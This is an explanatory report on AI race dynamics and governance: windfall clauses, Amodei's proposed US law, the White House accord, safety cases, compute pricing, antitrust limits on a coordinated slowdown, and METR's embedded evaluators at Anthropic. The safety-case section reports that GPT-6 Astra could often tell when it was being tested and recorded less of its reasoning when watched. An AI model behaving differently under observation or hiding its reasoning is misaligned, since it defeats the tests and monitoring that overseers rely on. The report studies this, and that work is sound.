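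Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In their main example, two companies that don't yet know which is ahead would both gain by pledging the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4.

The clause is much weaker when the race is very close. By the same formula, two companies that are exactly level still choose no safety at all unless they pledge the whole prize, because the company that takes fewer precautions wins whatever was not pledged.

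Companies also have to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues argue that a windfall clause is credible because companies would rarely want to abandon it after learning who was ahead. But they compare keeping the clause with having no clause. A company that has won the race would do better by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner to keep the money, they have as much reason to race as before.

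OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, before there was any money above the cap to hand over, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

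## What can a shared standard or a law do that a promise cannot?

A shared standard or a law can make every lab hold back at once, so a careful lab doesn't fall behind the others. A law can also punish a lab that breaks it. Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 give a rough idea of how much this matters. The company said that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model to develop more capable ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may lengthen its own wait later, and asking for a law is easier than obeying one.

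### How a common rule changes the race

Suppose one lab is two months ahead of another. If only the leader pauses for two months, it loses its lead. If a law makes both labs pause for two months, the leader is still two months ahead when they start again.

A temporary limit on capability can erase the leader's advantage. Suppose an agency blocks all models above a certain level until June. The leader reaches that level in January and the second lab in March, so they are tied in June. In Armstrong's model, a tie is the most dangerous position, so lifting the limit could start a riskier race than the one it interrupted, unless the labs had used the time to make their models safer.

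A law can also use fines to reduce what a lab gains by cutting corners. In the earlier example from Han's game with a 60% risk of disaster, cutting corners earned a lab 0.96 a round more than caution if its rival was careful, and 3.2 more if its rival was careless. An expected fine of 1 a round would keep two careful labs careful, but it would have to exceed 3.2 to make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. If the regulator caught only half of all breaches, the fines would have to be twice these amounts to have the same effect.

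If every lab has to agree to a standard, the least willing one can decide how strict it is. Suppose six labs would accept delays of at most 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months. A standard that needed everyone's consent would impose no delay, while one that needed the consent of only four labs could impose a two-month delay. A legislature can impose a delay without any lab's consent, though labs can lobby it. But it usually can't bind foreign labs, which would be free to catch up.

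### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI down without halting it. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether the lab was keeping its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

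In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them and notes that the law would cover only frontier companies. Three of the principles deal mainly with safety practice:

- Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
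- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.

The fourth principle is the 60-to-90-day wait, which an agency could extend. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Labs could still use a new model for safety work during the wait.

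How much a wait slows a lab depends on how useful the new model is to its researchers. If the model would make research k times as fast as the older models do, a wait of W days sets the lab back by

W × (1 − 1/k) days.

The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the lab back by 45 days. The loss would probably be smaller today, because researchers could keep using older models that already provide much of the help. But if a future model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set the lab back by 81 days. The rule would therefore matter most if AI research suddenly accelerated.

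A 90-day wait would also limit a lab to about four generations of models a year, each built with the help of the one before. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. But the proposed law would apply only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a lab might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, depending on how the agency measured them.

Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceeded them without strong enough safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He doesn't suggest specific thresholds, so no one can tell how much the rule would slow any lab.

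He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them. Both conditions would help if Congress could agree only on a weak standard, because state legislatures and courts could still demand more.

Amodei wants to make it harder for countries not covered by the law to catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely.

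Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that a slowdown can't work because Chinese labs won't follow American rules. It cites a report that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. But in November, the same model was 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on Artificial Analysis's index.

Chip controls may also fail to change whether a laggard wants to race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while a laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The article criticizes Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with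 Beijing. Still, a laggard without enough chips may be unable to overtake the leader even if it wants to.

Some critics want a much stricter common rule. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that exceeds human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would remove the incentive to build such AI first, at least for American labs. Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

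### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
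- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord contains no penalties and has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply while one tested its models much more thoroughly. It doesn't limit speed either, so Gan's labs race as fast under it as they did before.

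On 3 December, after meeting the companies, the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting. These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to judge whether the standards are any good, especially if each company writes its own.

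The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this could be the most important part of the accord if it lets them cooperate without breaking competition law. The companies accepted that turning the accord into law "over time" might make sense. But Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules. It came shortly before the November elections, when more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. If the accord satisfies some of those voters, it could delay a law that would bind the companies.

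### What existing laws require

Existing laws deal mostly with safety practice. The table compares the accord with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The laws apply to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | When it applies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of models sold in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
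| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
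| White House accord | Six companies | Monitoring, audits, board oversight | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

None of these limits how fast a lab may improve its models. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. This power applies to models on the European market, so a lab could comply and still use the model to build the next one. California requires large labs to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't let the officials stop that use.

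The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that covers development. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its serious risks to be acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Each company judges the risks of its own models, the same weakness that made Anthropic's old pledge hard to rely on, but a regulator can examine the company's reasoning.

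The fines may be too small to deter a lab that expects to gain a lot from a breach. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was about $35 billion, or $1 million roughly every 15 minutes. The largest EU fine would be about $1 billion, less than half the $2.3 billion that selling Mythos to everyone would have added to a single quarter's revenue in the earlier illustration. An order to withdraw a model would be a much stronger deterrent.

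### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to present a safety case before continuing to train a model. A safety case describes how the model might cause serious harm and gives evidence that it can't, or that safeguards would prevent it.

Anthropic considered the unclear evidence about biological risk a weak basis for asking others to act. If a lab were required to prove that continuing is acceptably safe, the same evidence would be a reason to stop.

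The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Its testers found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests didn't prove much. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

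The effect on speed would depend on whether a lab had to stop training while it prepared its safety case and waited for a decision. Suppose each stage of training takes three months and each safety case takes two. If training stops for those two months, each stage takes five months and the lab moves at 60% of its old speed. If the lab can do all the safety work while it trains, it loses no time.

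Unlike a fixed waiting period, requiring labs to make a convincing safety case before proceeding would reward those that are good at safety research. A lab that could make its case in one month would overtake an equally capable one that needed three. Labs would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety, but also to write cases that only looked convincing.

Much would therefore depend on who judges the case. If the lab judges its own, the requirement would be little better than a promise. An outside reviewer would need enough expertise to find flaws in a lab's argument and the power to stop training, and would have to apply the same standard to every lab.

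### Changing the price of computing power

A government could also try to make the race safer by changing the price of computing power, which labs use for both capability and safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. A lab's performance is p = B × X_p^β, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the labs. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

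s = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of avoiding a disaster, and odds of 3 mean a 75% chance. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how strongly extra computing power improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a higher price makes a lab buy half as much computing power for both safety research and improving its model, the safety research suffers, but the model also becomes weaker and so easier to make safe. The second effect is larger if θ is greater than α/β, and Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a race between identical labs safer under the same condition.

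Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, halving a lab's computing power raises a 50% chance of avoiding disaster to 54%. If θ is 0.5, the same cut lowers the chance to 46%. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a government that taxed computing power couldn't be sure the tax made the race safer.

Subsidies can be just as unpredictable. A large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the favoured lab may spend much of it on performance and its rivals may cut back on safety to keep up.

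Whether it is best to subsidise the more careful lab depends on how the labs differ. If one lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, then subsidising the worried lab is better. But if the labs differ in how much they think a disaster would hurt them, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. The subsidy reduces that lab's pressure to cut corners, while the more worried lab stays fairly careful even as it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples of their model, but did not prove that they always hold.

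A lab can use cheap computing power for anything, so a subsidy for safety work alone would be better targeted. In Han's game, paying labs slightly more than 3.2 a round to work safely would affect their choices as much as fining them that amount for unsafe work. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Han and colleagues that both subsidies and taxes can reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. Both require the government to tell safe work from unsafe work, a difficulty that a general price on computing power avoids.

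### Do such rules protect the leading labs?

Some critics think that leading labs want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation.

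The basic worry is reasonable because some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue, but 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. How well that protects smaller companies depends on how the law defines a frontier model. Hot Air reports a claim that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York and about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of that size would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. If the claim is accurate, the bill would cover far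 more companies than Amodei's reply suggests, unless it also exempted those with low revenue.

A capability limit would also be an odd way for the leading lab to protect itself, because that lab would have to stop first. A lab that was behind would gain more. Anthropic had the top model on Artificial Analysis's index that month, so it stood to lose its lead. This counts against one critic's suggestion, quoted by Hot Air, that Anthropic had missed its training schedule and wanted the law to make its rivals wait.

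Hot Air also objects that many outside evaluators share funders, friends and a social movement (effective altruism) with Anthropic's founders. An evaluator with close ties to one lab might judge its rivals more harshly, though Hot Air goes too far in treating these ties as control. Amodei's proposal would allow evaluators to come directly from the government, which would reduce the risk of such bias if the government could hire people with enough expertise.

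Regulation that kept out new competitors might still make the race safer. Armstrong's and Gan's models both predict less risk with fewer labs, and in Jensen and colleagues' model a lab without serious rivals can be very safe. But keeping competitors out would also leave customers with less choice and give a few companies more power.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei gives officials a lot of power without explaining how to stop them from abusing it. An official who can block a model could use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Amodei would require regulators to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, which should make abuse harder to hide. But Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of Claude had gone through two courts by September, and a lab whose model was blocked during a dispute that long could lose its lead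 even if it eventually won.

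## Does competition law let rivals agree to slow down?

American competition law lets AI labs share safety findings and lets each lab slow down on its own. An agreement between labs to slow down is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a cartel. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would avoid that risk, since companies that obey a legal limit aren't conspiring.

### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

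Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever their motives or effects.

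The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could classify an agreement among AI labs to develop models more slowly as a restriction of output. The labs' customers would get a weaker product for the same money, much as oil customers pay more when oil companies agree to pump less. If the agreement had no purpose other than restricting output, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful.

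In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks judges might apply the more lenient rule of reason to a monitored pause that starts when a model fails a safety test. His reason is that the danger from frontier AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the labs.

Even then, the labs would have to show that the pause helped competition, and a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes this hard. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress wrote the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry can't decide otherwise. Labs that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is too dangerous would be making much the same argument as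 the engineers.

Labs could argue instead that preventing a disaster supports competition, since a disaster could destroy the market or frighten customers away from every lab. This argument is stronger for joint safety research than for a slowdown. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

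Losing in court could be expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber would lose $6 and could recover $18, so 20 million subscribers could recover $360 million. That is about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but business customers, who spend far more, might also sue. Felstead expects the prospect of years of litigation to turn company lawyers against a pause, even if the labs might eventually win.

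### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

The table ranks five ways for labs to hold back or cooperate, from the least legal risk to the most. The ranking is approximate, because it depends on how courts would apply old cases to a new industry.

| What the labs do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab slows down on its own | Low | Section 1 applies only to agreements |
| Share safety findings | Low | Technical warnings don't restrict what anyone sells |
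| Set common testing standards | Moderate | Standards can improve products but also exclude rivals |
| Agree on conditions for release | High | One lab's test result can delay another lab's product |
| Agree on limits to training speed | Highest | The agreement directly restricts development |

Courts allow competitors to match one another's behaviour as long as they haven't agreed to do so. A lab that slows down on its own can therefore still watch its rivals and respond to them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can both slow down this way. The law permits that outcome but makes it harder to reach, because rivals that don't trust one another can't exchange promises without legal risk. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could become evidence of an agreement once a rival accepts it.

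In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats. Labs can point to that statement to support sharing safety findings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as the digital traces of an attack, but not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. It doesn't settle whether labs can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Technical information can also be hard to separate from competitive information, because a lab that warned its rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would also be telling them how advanced that model was.

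Shared tests carry more risk because the companies that write them can favour their own products. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together what Holland & Knight calls partial protection. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. Two labs could therefore use the act to run a joint safety laboratory, but not to agree to train new models more slowly. The act also protects organisations that write technical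 standards, but not the competitors who take part in writing them.

Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other labs, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but high if the labs sign a pact.

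In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend but still works like an agreement among the labs. Courts disagree about a similar arrangement among hotels. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by customers who say that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room rates by giving private data to the same pricing software and following its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

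The features that would make a pause work also increase its legal risk. Labs need clear commitments, checks on one another and consequences for cheating, but these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### When carmakers agreed not to do better

Competitors can also agree to keep safety low. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

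The cars sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete on this. It didn't object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refilled the tank.

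AI labs could do something similar with the biology filters that, by Amodei's account, put Anthropic at a disadvantage. If every lab agreed to use the same, weaker filter, Anthropic would no longer be at a disadvantage and its rivals would lose nothing, but the public would be less safe. A safer agreement would set a minimum and leave every lab free to do more. Regulators can't easily tell the two agreements apart, because companies would describe both as common safety standards.

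The carmakers' case is also a warning to labs that want to slow down for good reasons. EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development, as an agreement to slow down would. It allows exceptions when an agreement improves products or technical progress and consumers get a fair share of the benefit, among other conditions. Labs might argue that safer models meet this test, but they would have to prove it.

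### The dispute of autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

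Amodei and Altman may disagree less than it seems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the three companies' talks appear to be about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. Such talks may well be legal already, but an agreed limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei also wants, probably isn't. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

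Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, suspects large companies of trying to keep out competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, doesn't want a few companies with similar commercial interests to write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

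Other officials were more encouraging about safety work. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for it and offered to meet any frontier lab with concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. But neither said that labs could agree to develop AI more slowly, so their reassurance is of little use to a lab that wants such an agreement.

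On 18 September, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company also known as xAI. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They cite the statement that lab employees signed in July as evidence that the agreement began earlier. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

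The plaintiffs' case looks weak on the public evidence. Praising an essay isn't promising to slow down, and nobody named an amount or a date. The July statement asked for government action, and US courts generally protect competitors who lobby together.

The subscribers also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. In a case about Google's search agreements, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that they would have had better search options without the agreements. The AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that they would have had better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the subscribers sued. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but it had its own safety reasons.

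Private messages between the companies could change this, and plaintiffs can usually demand them if a case goes far enough. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That procedural decision didn't settle whether rivals may agree to slow down.

### What an exemption would need

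In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but several wanted clearer guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines for cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. They began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One submission proposed protecting research partnerships whose members had less than 25% of the market. A threshold like that would do little to help labs agree to a slowdown, because an agreement small enough to qualify would leave out the largest labs and so hardly slow AI development.

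Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer, called a business review letter, would be useful for joint testing. But it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so it offers limited protection for a slowdown.

The White House accord doesn't solve the problem either, even though President Trump signed it and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up fuel prices, and held that they would have had no immunity even if government officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

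Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added the exemption to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of Congress were still trying to add chip export controls to that bill in November. Even if Congress passes the exemption, it would not protect labs that agree to slow down in response to a danger they have warned one another about.

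An exemption for slowing down would have to specify which limits the labs could agree on and for how long. It would also have to block lawsuits by states and private parties, not just by the federal government. To prevent abuse, the exemption could require government officials to attend the meetings and keep records, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and leave each lab free to exceed any safety standard. Smaller labs would need a say, or the largest ones could write rules that only they could afford to follow.

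The Defense Production Act of 1950 already offers a process with several of these safeguards. The president can approve a voluntary agreement between competitors to help meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this process during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for a slowdown, an administration would have to consider the speed of AI development a threat to national defence, but Trump's officials have mostly argued that slowing down would create such a threat.

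Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require labs to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold. The labs would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. He doesn't expect Congress to act soon.

An American exemption for a voluntary agreement also wouldn't protect labs in Europe. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for joining a cartel, which for Anthropic would be about $3.5 billion.

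## Can outside evaluators inside a lab confirm that it is holding back?

Outside evaluators could confirm that a lab is holding back if they could see its unreleased models and computing records and could tell rivals what they found. No lab had publicly given them that job by the end of November 2026. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in mostly judge whether models behave safely and safeguards work, though one study measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

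### What a rival would need to know

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to slow down as long as the other did. To check on Anthropic, OpenAI would have to know which models Anthropic had trained but not released, how capable they were, and how much computing power it was using to develop stronger ones. It would also have to know whether Anthropic was observing any specific holds, such as its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

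Tests of released models can't confirm that a lab is holding back, because the lab can keep training models after it stops releasing them. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still internal in early November.

Leaving out unreleased models can also make a lab look slower than it is. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but the internal models ruled that out. A public model may also be weaker than the version a lab reserves for itself and a few vetted users. Tests of a finished model also can't show how many chips the lab is using to develop the next one.

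An evaluator inside the lab could see all of these things before a release. That would shorten the deployment gap, and a shorter gap makes secret racing less profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that they have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. These exceptions should matter little for checking pace, because an evaluator can see that a lab is training a model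 without knowing how it is built.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

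Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. It can make METR remove information in a few narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This would make a broken promise harder to hide, even if Anthropic could remove the details.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Both kinds of examiner can look at records themselves instead of relying on a report from the company, but the comparison works less well for staffing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades. He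 expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

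A small team would probably notice a secret training run more easily than an isolated safety failure. Suppose evaluators read a random tenth of a lab's records and recognise any sign of a breach in them. They have a 10% chance of finding a breach that appears in one record, and about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding one that appears in 20. A frontier training run occupies many chips and employees for weeks, so it should appear in far more than 20 records, while a researcher's brief use of a new model during a 14-day hold might appear in only one. Evaluators could still miss the training run if the lab controls which records they see.

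The comparison with bank examiners is weakest when it comes to the evaluators' power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, which is acceptable because other banks can rely on the regulator to act. AI labs have no such regulator, so a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would need to see at least some of the findings.

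### The study of Anthropic's speed

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It looked at test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

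METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A rival that watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs could therefore have missed most of the acceleration.

The study began before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and is separate from that promise, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had no limit on its pace of development, so METR was not checking compliance with one. But the study shows that outsiders can roughly measure a lab's pace and publish a result that is awkward for the lab. It came out less than two months after Amodei called for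 the industry to slow down, and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

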